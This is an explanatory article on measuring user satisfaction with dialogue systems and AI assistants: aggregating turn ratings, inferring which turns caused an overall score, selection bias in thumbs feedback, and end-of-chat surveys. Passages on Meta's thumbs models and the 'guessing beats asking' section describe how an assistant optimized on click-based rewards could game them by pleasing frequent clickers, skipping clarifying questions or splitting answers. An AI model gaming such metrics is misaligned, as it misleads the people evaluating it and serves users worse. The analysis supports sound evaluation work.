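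Like an aggregation rule, a predictor of dialogue ratings should have to beat the plain average of turn ratings. Both methods should use the same turn predictions and the same test dialogues, so that any difference comes from how they combine the turns. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval for the difference by repeatedly drawing random samples of users, with all their dialogues, and comparing the two methods on each sample. Sampling turns independently would make the result look more certain than it is, because thousands of turns may come from only ten users.

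Overall accuracy can be misleading when most users are satisfied. Suppose that users are dissatisfied with 150 of 1,000 turns, and a predictor marks 200 turns as dissatisfied, of which 90 really are. Its precision is 90/200 = 0.45, its recall is 90/150 = 0.60, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.60}{0.45 + 0.60} \approx 0.51.$$

The predictor's accuracy is 83%. A program that labels every turn satisfactory is 85% accurate but never identifies a dissatisfied user. Reports should give precision and recall for dissatisfied cases, along with the share of such cases in the data.

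They should also state which ratings count as dissatisfied. Bodigutla and colleagues and Wang and colleagues treat a rating of 3 differently, so their F1 scores aren't comparable. The scores for SPUR and PRAISE aren't comparable either, because they average the F1 scores of the classes differently. For SPUR, Lin and colleagues weight each class by its size, which can hide poor results for a small dissatisfied group, whereas for PRAISE, Kim and colleagues weight every class equally.

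## Finding the turns behind an overall rating

A company that collects one rating per conversation still has to decide which replies to fix. To do this, it has to apply the aggregation rules in reverse and infer which turns led to the overall rating.

### Why one score isn't enough

Suppose a user rates a four-turn dialogue 2 out of 5. If overall ratings follow the mean of the turn ratings, the turns could have been rated 2, 2, 2 and 2, and every reply needs work. If overall ratings follow the worst turn, the turns could have been rated 5, 5, 5 and 2, and only the last reply needs work.

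Even when we know the rule that combines turn ratings into an overall rating, many sequences of turn ratings can fit the same overall rating. For example, four ratings from 1 to 5 can form 5⁴ = 625 sequences. An overall rating of 2 fits 35 of them if it is the mean, 125 if it is the last turn's rating, and 4⁴ − 3⁴ = 175 if it is the minimum.

Several dialogues together can narrow this down, provided that similar turns deserve similar ratings. Suppose that every reply is either an answer, worth $a$, or a refusal, worth $b$, and that users average their turn ratings. A dialogue with three answers and one refusal gets a 4, and a dialogue with two of each gets a 3. Then

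$$\frac{3a+b}{4}=4, \qquad \frac{2a+2b}{4}=3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a=5,\; b=1.$$

This works only because the proportions of answers and refusals differ between dialogues. If every dialogue had three answers and one refusal, $a=b=4$ would fit just as well. Turns that merely accompany success, such as a closing pleasantry, may also get credit for it.

A turn's rating can also differ from its contribution to the overall rating, as when the traveller gave the faulty first reply a 5. Some of the methods below estimate ratings and others estimate contributions.

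### Models trained on overall ratings

*Estimation method of user satisfaction using N-gram-based dialog history model* (Hara, Kitaoka and Takeda, 2010) predicts only one rating per user, although later papers cite it as an early attempt to recover turn ratings. People used a voice-controlled music player on their own computers until they had played at least five songs or spent over forty minutes, and then rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled what the user and the system did with dialogue acts, such as "confirm keyword" or "play song". For each rating, they trained an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each act is given the acts just before it. A new user's session gets the rating whose model assigns the highest probability to its sequence of acts.

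The best model was right 34.4% of the time across six classes, which were the five ratings and a class for users who failed the task. Always guessing the most common class, a rating of 4, would have been right for 30% of the 518 users. Most of the model's advantage came from identifying failed sessions. Among the 449 users who completed the task, it was right for 135 (30%), while always guessing 4 would have been right for 35%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, which was designed to ignore how common each rating was.

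Hara and colleagues had no turn ratings to test against, so their 34% figure doesn't show whether turn ratings can be recovered. Schmitt and colleagues nonetheless describe it as accuracy "at any point in the dialogue", and Ultes and colleagues also present the study as deriving turn ratings.

Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, tried to recover ratings for individual turns from overall ratings. They used hidden Markov models, which treat each visible event as the product of an unseen state. They trained one model on the dialogues with each overall rating from 1 to 7, then joined the seven models together. For a new dialogue, an algorithm finds the most probable path through the joined model, and each dialogue act gets the rating of the part the path is in at that point. The method assumes that a turn deserves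 the rating of the dialogues it is typical of. For example, if the system's requests for a reason occur mainly in dialogues rated 6, such a request tends to get a 6.

Greetings and routine questions are typical of all dialogues. The simplest model, which did not account for them, matched the true turn ratings only 5 to 13% of the time, below the 14% expected by chance. The best model added states for these common sequences, which leave the previous rating unchanged.

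One annotator, who had not taken part in the dialogues, supplied the true ratings. She rated every turn for three qualities, such as smoothness, in 90 text chats with a system about animals and 100 chats in which one person listened to another. The table shows how often the predictions matched her ratings, with ranges covering the three qualities:

| Trained on | Animal chats | Listening chats |
|---|---|---|
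| Nothing (chance) | 14% | 14% |
| Overall ratings, best version | 18–20% | 21–26% |
| Turn ratings | 28% | 42–44% |

For the listening chats, training a model on only 90 dialogues with turn ratings (last row) worked better than training one on about 1,250 dialogues with overall ratings (the row above).

Training on turn ratings can't make up for poor inputs, though. When each of the seven ratings counts equally, the model trained on turn ratings was right only 22 to 24% of the time, against 16 to 20% for the best version without them. A dialogue act records that the system asked a question, but not whether the question made sense. Schmitt and colleagues found the same limit with their Interaction Quality labels. Their model averaged about 62% correct over the five scores with inputs such as the speech recogniser's confidence, but only 27% with dialogue acts alone.

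### Learning from customers' messages

The user's own words contain more information than dialogue acts. *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning* (Song, Bing and colleagues, 2019) uses customers' words to analyse their chats with human staff on a large Chinese shopping platform. In multiple-instance learning, a model is trained on labels for groups of items and has to infer labels for the individual items. Here, each group is a dialogue labelled with the customer's star rating, and the items are the customer's messages.

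For each message $m$, a neural network estimates the probabilities $p_m$ that it is negative, neutral or positive, taking nearby staff messages into account. The prediction for the whole dialogue is a weighted average,

$$y = \sum_m \alpha_m p_m,$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_m$ add up to 1. Training adjusts the network until $y$ matches the customer's stars, which the researchers grouped into unsatisfied, met and well satisfied. The formula makes the problem solvable by assuming that a dissatisfied customer is one whose important messages are negative.

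Song and colleagues had all the messages labelled for sentiment and used these labels only for testing. The model correctly classified 82% of messages about clothes and 65% of messages about make-up. Since 79% of the clothes messages and 72% of the make-up messages were neutral, labelling every message neutral would do almost as well on clothes and better on make-up. But that would never identify a negative message, whereas the model's F1 scores for negative messages were 0.56 for clothes and 0.52 for make-up. The method recovers some information about single messages, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty separating positive and negative messages from neutral ones.

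Even perfect sentiment labels would not measure the quality of the staff's replies. In one of the paper's examples, a customer complains about a long wait before anyone has replied, so no reply caused the negative message. A customer who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong will write a neutral message. Negative messages are still a good place to start looking for a fault, but the fault may lie several turns earlier or outside the conversation.

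### Splitting the score into rewards

Common training methods for assistants need a reward for each reply, meaning a number that training tries to increase. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, derived such rewards from 1,656 video conversations between people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. The method assumes that this rating $R$ is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ for the turns:

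$$R \approx \sum_{t} r_t.$$

The conversations averaged 159 turns, so a single sum barely constrains the rewards of individual turns. The best method that used only the sum gave nearly every turn the same reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a local signal, the listener's facial expression. Training also pushes a turn's reward towards 1 if the listener looks positive in response and towards 0 otherwise.

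When the model was trained on the sum alone, turns that drew a positive facial expression had rewards only 0.007 higher on average than other turns. Adding the expressions to the training raised the difference to 0.063, and the rewards still added up to the overall rating almost as accurately (a mean squared error of 177, compared with 172). But because the training used those same expressions, the larger difference mostly confirms that the training worked. Separately, annotators read the text and judged whether the next remark would leave the listener with a positive feeling. Their scores were 0.087 higher for remarks that had drawn a positive expression. Facial expressions therefore carry some information about how a remark comes across, but the listeners themselves never rated individual turns.

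Lee and colleagues also used the rewards to train a chatbot based on the language model Llama 2. Crowdworkers said they would talk to it again in 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the model without this training and 11% for one trained on the sum alone. The rewards were clearly useful on average, but they could still attribute a poor rating to the wrong turn in a particular conversation.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) gives a language model the transcript and the final score, and instructs it to divide the score into rewards for one speaker's remarks that add up to the total. The rewards added up far more closely, with a squared error of 25. However, a close sum doesn't show that the model identified the remarks that mattered, because equal rewards would add up perfectly. Remarks that drew a positive expression received no higher rewards than others (a difference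 of −0.001), and adding written descriptions of the listener's face and voice raised the difference only to 0.012.

In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The language model gave the question a neutral or slightly positive score when it had only the text, but a clearly negative score when it also had the descriptions. The paper suggests that the question may have made the listener uncomfortable, which is plausible, but nobody asked the listener to confirm this. It also warns that small changes to the instructions can change the scores considerably.

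### Leaving turns out

Another approach, from research on role-played conversations between language models, such as negotiations, estimates what would have happened without a given turn. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses a language model to read the finished dialogue and attribute the final score to individual utterances. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, object that this method considers only the outcome that occurred, although a good proposal may make better outcomes possible than the one the speakers reached.

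They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the expected final score if the dialogue contains only the utterances in the set $S$, with the partner's responses, and continues from there. To estimate it, a program deletes the other utterances, language models play out the rest of the conversation, and another model scores the result. The share of utterance $i$ is

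$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ utterances. This is the average amount that the utterance adds, over all orders in which one could put the utterances back. In the paper's example with three utterances, the second adds 1.2 when it comes first, 0.8 after the first utterance, 1.0 after the third, and 0.6 after both. Two of the six orders put it first and two put it last, so its share is (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6)/6 = 0.9.

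Once $v$ is known, only this division meets a short list of fairness conditions, so the ambiguity disappears. The remaining uncertainty is in $v$, which is accurate only if the simulated partners react as people would and the scoring model judges as they would. For the passport conversation, the simulation would even need accurate information about how long the passport office takes.

Five experts compared the Shapley shares with those from *Sotopia-RL* in 14 scenarios, and found the Shapley shares fairer in 67% of comparisons and the *Sotopia-RL* shares fairer in 16%. The experts were outside observers, and the dialogues had no human participants who could have rated the turns.

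Anyone using this method to find faults should keep the original shares. Feng and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 10, and in an example with four utterances, shares of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.8, 4.2, 10 and 0. The last utterance helped a little, but an utterance that did harm could also have a rescaled score of 0.

*SocialRL* (2026) scores each utterance directly instead of splitting the final score. A language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as whether an utterance advances the speaker's goal, and scores the utterance by the share of criteria it meets. Training then adds a separate reward for the outcome. A poor utterance can therefore score badly in a successful dialogue, but the scores are based on the language model's criteria and don't explain why a user gave a particular overall rating.

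### Testing a suspected turn

None of these studies compared its results with users' ratings of the turns in their own dialogues. An analyst should therefore treat the turns that such a method identifies as possible causes of the overall rating and check them in two ways.

An analyst can start by collecting turn ratings for a small random sample of dialogues. The listening chats suggest that as few as 90 dialogues can be useful. If the aim is to find causes, users should rate the turns after the dialogue ends. The analyst can then test whether the method finds the bad turns better than two crude rules: giving every turn the dialogue's overall rating, and always blaming the last turn.

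The second is to change the suspected reply and collect new overall ratings. In the passport case, a random half of the test users would get the original first reply, and the other half would get one that mentions the ten-week wait and the express form. Both groups would have to continue the conversation themselves, because the later turns depend on the first reply. If overall ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 90 users per group give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the 5% significance level.

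A reply may have contributed to a low overall rating even if repairing it doesn't raise the rating. Suppose users judge a dialogue by its worst turn, and the turns deserve 5, 1, 1 and 5. Repairing only one of the bad turns leaves the overall rating at 1, but repairing both raises it to 5. To test two suspect turns, the analyst therefore needs four versions of the dialogue: the original, two with a single repair each, and one with both repairs.

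## Reading thumbs ratings of language model assistants

Users attach a thumbs rating to a particular reply, but the rating may not measure satisfaction with that reply alone. The user has seen the whole dialogue up to that point, and she chose when to click and which reply to rate, if any. Researchers may therefore still have to infer her satisfaction with the reply, as they do when they have only an overall score.

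### What a click records

A thumbs up may rate the latest response or the whole conversation, and an analyst can't tell which from the click alone. Suppose an assistant gives a user four useless suggestions for fixing her printer and then one that works, and she clicks thumbs up. She may mean that the fifth suggestion was good, or that the conversation was worth the trouble. Raters who score Response Quality or Interaction Quality follow written rules about which to judge, but users normally have no such rules.

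*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a plugin that lets people share their conversations with language models. Users can give a thumbs rating to each reply as it arrives, or to the entire conversation afterwards. Anyone using such data should check whether a thumbs up refers to a reply or a conversation.

A thumbs rating also reduces the user's opinion to two values, and users may set different thresholds between them, as they did between a 3 and a 4 in Wang and colleagues' data. Among users who would give a 3, one might click thumbs up, another might click thumbs down, and a third might not click.

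Some feedback is about the assistant in general rather than a particular reply. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 94 respondents said they gave feedback to comment on a specific use, while 32 said they wanted to express social or ethical concerns about ChatGPT. A user with such concerns might give a good answer a low rating.

### From a feeling to a click

Several things have to happen before a user's opinion becomes a rating:

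1. The user reads the reply and forms an opinion of it, or of the dialogue so far.
2. The interface offers a button for that reply, and she notices it.
3. Her opinion is strong enough, or feedback seems useful enough, to be worth a click.
4. She clicks instead of typing a complaint, rephrasing her request or leaving.
5. She chooses which reply to mark.

If the process stops at any of the first four steps, the log shows no click, so a user who got what she needed can look the same as one who closed the window in anger. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give assistants poor feedback or none, found that participants' most common strategy when a conversation went badly was to end it. One said that it can be so bad "that you just restart the whole conversation". Some of the worst dialogues may therefore receive no thumbs down.

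A missing click isn't a neutral rating. In an invented example, users like 800 of 1,000 replies. They click thumbs up on 1% of the replies they like and thumbs down on 5% of the rest, which gives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Of the 982 replies without a click, they like 792 and dislike 190. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, although users like 80% of the replies. If they had the same opinions of the same replies but clicked on 4% of those they liked and 1% of the rest, there would be 32 thumbs up and 2 thumbs down, and 94% of the clicks would be positive.

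In general, let $q$ be the share of replies that satisfy users, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances of a click on a satisfying and an unsatisfying reply. If every click reflects the user's opinion of the reply, the share of clicks that are positive is

$$p = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r_+}{r_-}.$$

The share of thumbs that are up equals the share of replies that satisfied the user only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. If the click rates are unknown and 1,000 replies get 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, the true share of satisfying replies could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every user who didn't click was dissatisfied, to 99%, if they were all satisfied.

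### Correcting for who clicks

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed assistant with 34% positive feedback but an estimated true quality of 83%. Both figures come from their own earlier filing. If the figures are right and the formula above applies, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

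Part of the bias comes from differences between topics, and an analyst can remove that part by reweighting. For example, suppose 9,000 replies about recipes get 90 clicks, 81 of them positive, and 1,000 replies about programming get 100 clicks, 40 of them positive. Of the 190 clicks, 64% are positive, but programming accounts for more than half of the clicks and only a tenth of the replies. Weighting each topic by its share of replies gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%.

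Reweighting works only if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. Morandi and Viswanathan call this a strong assumption. Using a public collection of prompts and replies scored by GPT-4, they simulated users who violated it, with clicks that depended on both topic and satisfaction. The plain average of the clicks was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only weak assumptions about click rates were off by 22 to 33 points, and a model with rough prior information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click was off by 4 to 13 points.

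Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can infer that information from the feedback itself, using how often thumbs up arrive and how far thumbs down outnumber them. But those two counts can't determine both the quality and the two click rates. The 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down in the example fit a quality of 80% with click rates of 1% on good responses and 5% on bad ones, but they fit a quality of 40% equally well if those rates are 2% and about 1.7%.

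Asking users to rate a random sample of replies is safer. If 80% of 400 answers are positive, the margin of error is about four points, and comparing the 80% with the share of positive clicks shows how much click rates differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users. Users no longer choose when to rate, but some will ignore the question, so some selection remains.

The people who click may also differ from other users. About 400 of the 526 respondents in *Constraining Participation* had used the thumbs at some point, judging by the percentages. Of these, 35% said they did so "sometimes" when they used ChatGPT, 25% about half the time, 23% most times and 6% every time. These rates seem high compared with those of deployed systems, where feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, according to Morandi and Viswanathan. Some of the gap comes from the difference in units, because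 a person who clicks once per visit may still leave most replies unrated. People may also overestimate how often they click, and a survey about feedback may attract those who like giving it.

If the survey answers are roughly right, the 29% who click most times or every time would produce more than half of all clicks. This estimate assumes that all clickers use ChatGPT equally often and click at most once per visit, and that "sometimes" means a fifth of visits and "most times" three quarters. An assistant could therefore improve its thumbs score by pleasing this minority while everyone else's opinion stays the same.

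### Meta's models of thumbs and continuation

Selection is harder to spot when a company trains a model to predict clicks. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed 15 versions of a language model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained one model to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up emoji, and another to predict whether she would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

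Each model reads the conversation and the latest reply and outputs a score $u$. Training minimises

$$-\bigl[s\log\sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u))\bigr],$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the score into a probability, and $s$ is 1 if the user reacted in that way and 0 if she didn't. For the thumbs model, a reply that the user liked without clicking has the same label as one she hated.

In a small study, both models largely agreed with Meta's main reward model about which versions of the assistant were better. That reward model was trained on annotators' choices between replies. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target.

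Users often did not rate early clarifying replies but did rate the final, concrete answer. The thumbs model therefore scored long-winded replies higher than clarifying questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible.

Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model can then learn to associate pleasantries with thumbs ratings. This differs from a recency effect because late turns just collect more clicks. Heart reactions have a similar problem with goodbyes.

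The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between types of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict labels from the type of use instead of the quality of the reply, and might score a dull piece of role-play above an excellent picture.

Finally, the models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who was delighted with the third reply may be more likely to click on the fourth, whatever it contains. This mood helps predict the click, but it is the same for every possible fourth reply, so it can't help choose between them.

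Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, so their relative importance is unknown. The thumbs they studied are emoji reactions in messaging apps, where people often send each other a thumbs up to mean "understood" or to close a conversation. The ending bias may be weaker where the thumbs are plain feedback buttons. The clarifying-question bias seems more likely to carry over to those buttons, because any user has more reason to reward an answer than a question.

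After finding these biases, Meta decided not to use the predictions as a direct reward, partly because a version of the assistant called V12 had failed. The reward model trained on user traffic scored V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But in a test with real users, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. V12's main reward came from annotators' preferences, so its failure is evidence of the risk of optimizing any imperfect reward too far, rather than of a problem specific to thumbs ratings.

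Meta kept the thumbs and continuation models as additional scores in rejection sampling, in which a model generates several replies to the same message, a scoring system ranks them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The thumbs model can then only affect the choice among replies that a model has already generated. Under direct optimisation, the assistant could keep changing its replies to raise the thumbs model's score.

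### When guessing beats asking

The bias against clarifying questions can reverse a comparison between two assistants. In an invented example, assistant A responds to ambiguous requests by guessing what the user means, and its answers get a thumbs up 3% of the time. Assistant B asks a clarifying question first. Its questions never get a thumbs up, but the answers that follow do 4% of the time. B therefore gets more thumbs up per request than A, but its rate per turn is only 2%, below A's 3%.

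| | A: guesses | B: asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs up | 30 | 40 |
| Thumbs up per reply | 3% | 2% |
| Thumbs up per dialogue | 3% | 4% |

A scores higher per reply, 3% to 2%, but B's dialogues end better. More data won't resolve the conflict, because both percentages are correct. Per-reply scores don't measure how dialogues end, and the company presumably cares more about whether users end up with a good answer.

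The per-reply average heavily penalizes asking questions before answering. If an assistant asks $k$ questions that get no thumbs up and its answer then gets one with probability $a$, the expected average is $a/(k+1)$. To beat the average for a guess with a 3% chance of a thumbs up, the answer needs more than a 6% chance after one question and more than a 9% chance after two.

A system that picks replies one at a time is even more biased toward guessing. At the first turn, it compares a question, which gets a thumbs up 0% of the time, with a guess, which gets one 3% of the time, so it always guesses. It would do so even if the answer after the question always got a thumbs up, because that rating counts only toward the later reply.

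Counting thumbs per dialogue corrects this but creates the opposite problem, because a longer dialogue has more chances to get a click. An assistant that splits one answer into three replies, each with an independent 2% chance of a thumbs up, gets at least one in 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of dialogues. It would beat B without helping anyone more. Evaluators should therefore report the number of replies per dialogue alongside both click rates, and ask users for an overall rating in a random sample of dialogues.

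### Labels from the next message

Companies can also infer satisfaction from the user's next message, without asking her to click anything. If she writes "that worked, thanks", the reply was probably good, and if she writes "no, I meant the other printer", it probably wasn't. These labels apply to a single reply, while rubric methods such as SPUR, by Lin and colleagues, use similar signs to score whole conversations.

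The largest published example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists. It classified messages automatically, so that no researcher had to read them. The analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). One classifier used the user's next message to label each interaction good, bad or unknown (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*).

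David Deming, one of the researchers, explains in the newsletter post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* why the team classified single messages instead of whole conversations. Many people keep one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics, so a label for the whole conversation would mix unrelated tasks. Because single messages often lack context, the team also gave the language model up to ten earlier messages.

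Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and four times as common by July 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*. Their share of interactions labeled good or bad therefore rose from 75% to 80%. This share excludes interactions labeled unknown, so it doesn't mean that 80% of users were satisfied. The ratio would also be four to one if 8% of interactions were good, 2% bad and 90% unknown.

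PPC Land reports that the labels correlated with the thumbs ratings users had given. National Review quotes the paper as saying that messages asking for information or advice were rated higher in quality by both the classifier and direct user feedback.

This agreement is reassuring, but it covers only replies that have both a thumb and a next-message label, which means the user clicked and then wrote something revealing. Users who do both are probably more expressive than average. The comparison can't show whether the labels are right for people who never click, and companies need the labels most for those people.

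Human annotators had trouble with the same task. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, notes that the team validated its classifiers on only 149 conversations from a public collection, and that annotators' agreement on interaction quality had a kappa of 0.13. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, that kappa means they agreed in about 57% of cases. Kappa can be low when one label dominates, so the figure may understate how well the annotators agreed, but it still suggests that a single label is weak evidence about a single reply. Averages over many messages can be more useful if the errors stay similar over time and across types of use.

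The type of use matters here as much as it does for thumbs. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a good-to-bad ratio of seven to one for self-expression, with the lowest ratios for multimedia and technical help. The replies may differ in quality across these uses, but users also write differently. Someone talking about her day is likely to write something warm, while someone fixing a program expects to send back error messages.

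A change in what people use an assistant for can therefore look like a change in quality. Suppose an assistant has two uses, one with a ratio of 7:1 and the other with 2:1. If the first grows from 40% to 64% of the labelled interactions, the overall ratio rises from 3:1 to 4:1 without any reply getting better. In the ChatGPT data, Deming reports that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% within a year, which would raise the overall ratio, while multimedia grew, which would lower it. Measuring how much the replies improved requires comparing ratios within each type of use.

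Next-message labels and thumbs miss different turns:

| What happens after the reply | Thumbs rating | Next-message label |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers a clarifying question | Usually none | Usually unknown |
| She corrects the assistant | Sometimes negative | Bad |
| She leaves, satisfied with the last answer | Sometimes positive | None |
| She gives up and starts a new conversation | Usually none | None |

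Clarifying questions score better when each assistant reply is judged by the user's next message than with thumbs ratings, because a neutral message counts as unknown and is left out of the ratio instead of lowering it. But this method can't score the last reply, which has no next message and often determines whether the user got what she wanted.

This method cannot assess dialogues with only one reply, which can be very common. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, split public chat logs into single-topic conversations and kept 66,371 about programming. Of these, 46,864 (71%) had a single turn. Some of those users then wrote about another topic, but a message on a new topic is little evidence of how good the previous answer was.

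Neither measure captures what users learn later. The traveller who needed a passport might have given the faulty first reply a thumbs up and written "great, now draft the letter", and the reply would have scored well on both measures. Nie and colleagues measured engagement for seven days after each change, but didn't report whether users still agreed with their ratings. A company could find out by asking a random sample of users a week later, including some who hadn't clicked a thumb, whether the answer turned out to be right.

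### What to report

1. **Coverage.** Give the number of replies, the number of clicks and the number of different users who clicked. State thumbs up and thumbs down separately, each as a share of all replies. "90% positive" could describe nine clicks or nine million.
2. **Position.** Show click rates for first, middle and last replies, and separate short dialogues from long ones. Zhang and colleagues found that satisfaction with coding help fell as conversations grew longer and users spent more of their messages on correcting errors. Tenth replies come only from long dialogues, so a low rating there may reflect a difficult task rather than a tired assistant.
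3. **Type of use.** Compare versions of an assistant within each type, then combine the results with the same fixed shares for both versions. Otherwise a change in what people ask for will affect the comparison.
4. **Replies and dialogues.** Give both click rates and the average number of replies. State the rule for where one dialogue ends and the next begins, such as a change of task or a long pause, because some users never open a new conversation.
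5. **Clarifying questions.** Count them separately. If an update raises thumbs per reply while the assistant asks fewer questions, check how the dialogues ended before calling it an improvement.
6. **The interface.** Record when the buttons moved, changed shape or appeared on more replies. Any of these can change the click rate overnight. When comparing two versions of an assistant, show both with the same buttons during the same weeks.
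7. **Users who didn't click.** Ask a random sample of them for a rating, and publish the result next to the thumbs.

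## Running and reading end-of-chat surveys

An end-of-chat survey asks about the whole conversation, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether a rating refers to one reply. But the operator has to decide when the conversation is over, and some users will have left by then.

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon used such a survey in the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams building "socialbots", which chat about films, sport, news and similar topics. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) explains that a short message at the start told users how to end the conversation and rate it. Afterwards, Alexa asked for a score from 1 to 5 with the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) describes a competition in which users started over a million conversations.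 Many users wanted to give scores such as "three and a half", and according to *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon changed the system to accept them.

The question is about talking to the socialbot again, which isn't quite the same as satisfaction. It suits a chat meant as entertainment, but the passport traveller could be very satisfied with an assistant and not need it again for ten years.

*Sounding Board* (2018) reports on a month of one socialbot's conversations, counting the 160,210 that lasted three or more turns. Users rated 43% of these, with an average of 3.65. If they would have rated the other 57% one point lower on average, the average for all the conversations would be about 3.1. The researchers left out shorter conversations because many of those users had started the socialbot by accident, but this also excluded anyone who gave up after a reply or two.

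Single ratings were also hard to interpret. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) analysed 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with the same socialbot. Users gave 44% of them the top rating of 5. An expert read 50 of these and rated 27 of them 4 or lower. Experts also compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make them more likely to use the bot again. They disagreed with the users' ratings for 45% of pairs rated one point apart, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and for 16% of pairs rated four points apart.

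Liang and colleagues treat these disagreements as noise in the users' ratings. Some of them probably are, but third parties often misjudge what users feel, so the experts may have been wrong too. Either way, the average of thousands of ratings can show which socialbot people prefer, but a one-point difference between two conversations means little.

### Surveys in ChatGPT and Claude Code

ChatGPT has asked users "Is this conversation helpful so far?", which they could answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. According to *How to get answers quickly and avoid features that flop*, from the product design newsletter Growth Dives, the question appeared sometimes after the first reply and sometimes at the end of a conversation. The usual thumbs for rating single replies were also on the screen, so a user could leave both kinds of rating. The newsletter suggests that the survey answers improve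 ChatGPT's replies in real time, but its only source is ChatGPT itself, which is poor evidence of what OpenAI does with the data.

The words "so far" make this a rating of the dialogue up to that point, like an Interaction Quality score given by the user herself. After the system's first answer, it is practically a rating of one turn. Combining early and late ratings into one percentage would mix turn-level and dialogue-level satisfaction.

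OpenAI's stated aim is closer to task success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says it cares more about whether users do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return. Users can find a conversation helpful without finishing their task, so the survey question doesn't measure this aim directly.

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey records only the rating or that the user dismissed the question. Claude Code may then separately ask for permission to upload the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. Anthropic says it can't use the ratings or these transcripts to train its models, and calls the survey a simple measure of satisfaction with the product.

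This protects users' privacy but limits what Anthropic can learn from a low rating. Without the transcript, nobody can look for the reply that caused it, and users who agree to share their transcripts may differ from those who don't.

The survey appears at random in eligible sessions. Anthropic's *Settings reference* states that Anthropic sets the probability remotely, except on three cloud services that don't receive remote settings, where the built-in value is 0.005. At that rate, 100,000 eligible sessions would produce 500 surveys. If users answered a tenth of them, there would be 50 ratings, and a result of 80% positive would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

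Other surveys in these products aren't about a particular conversation. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in workspace analytics* lists statements for members of an organisation to agree or disagree with, including one that ChatGPT Edu improves the quality of their work. Anthropic lets administrators of its Enterprise plan create surveys about how people use Claude. The answers may help an organisation decide whether to keep paying for the product, but they can't replace dialogue ratings.

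### When a chat counts as ended

An Alexa user ended a conversation by telling the socialbot to stop, but someone typing to an assistant may just switch to another window and come back the next day. The operator therefore needs a rule for when to show the survey. According to *Conversation Rating* by Quickchat AI, which sells chat assistants for websites, the company's survey appears after the assistant's second message, after 30 minutes of inactivity, or when the user closes the chat.

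| When the question appears | Who can still answer | What they can judge |
|---|---|---|
| After the second reply | Nearly everyone who received two replies | Only the opening |
| When the user closes the chat | Those who close it properly | The whole chat |
| After 30 minutes of inactivity | Those who still have it open or come back | The whole chat, and perhaps whether the advice worked |

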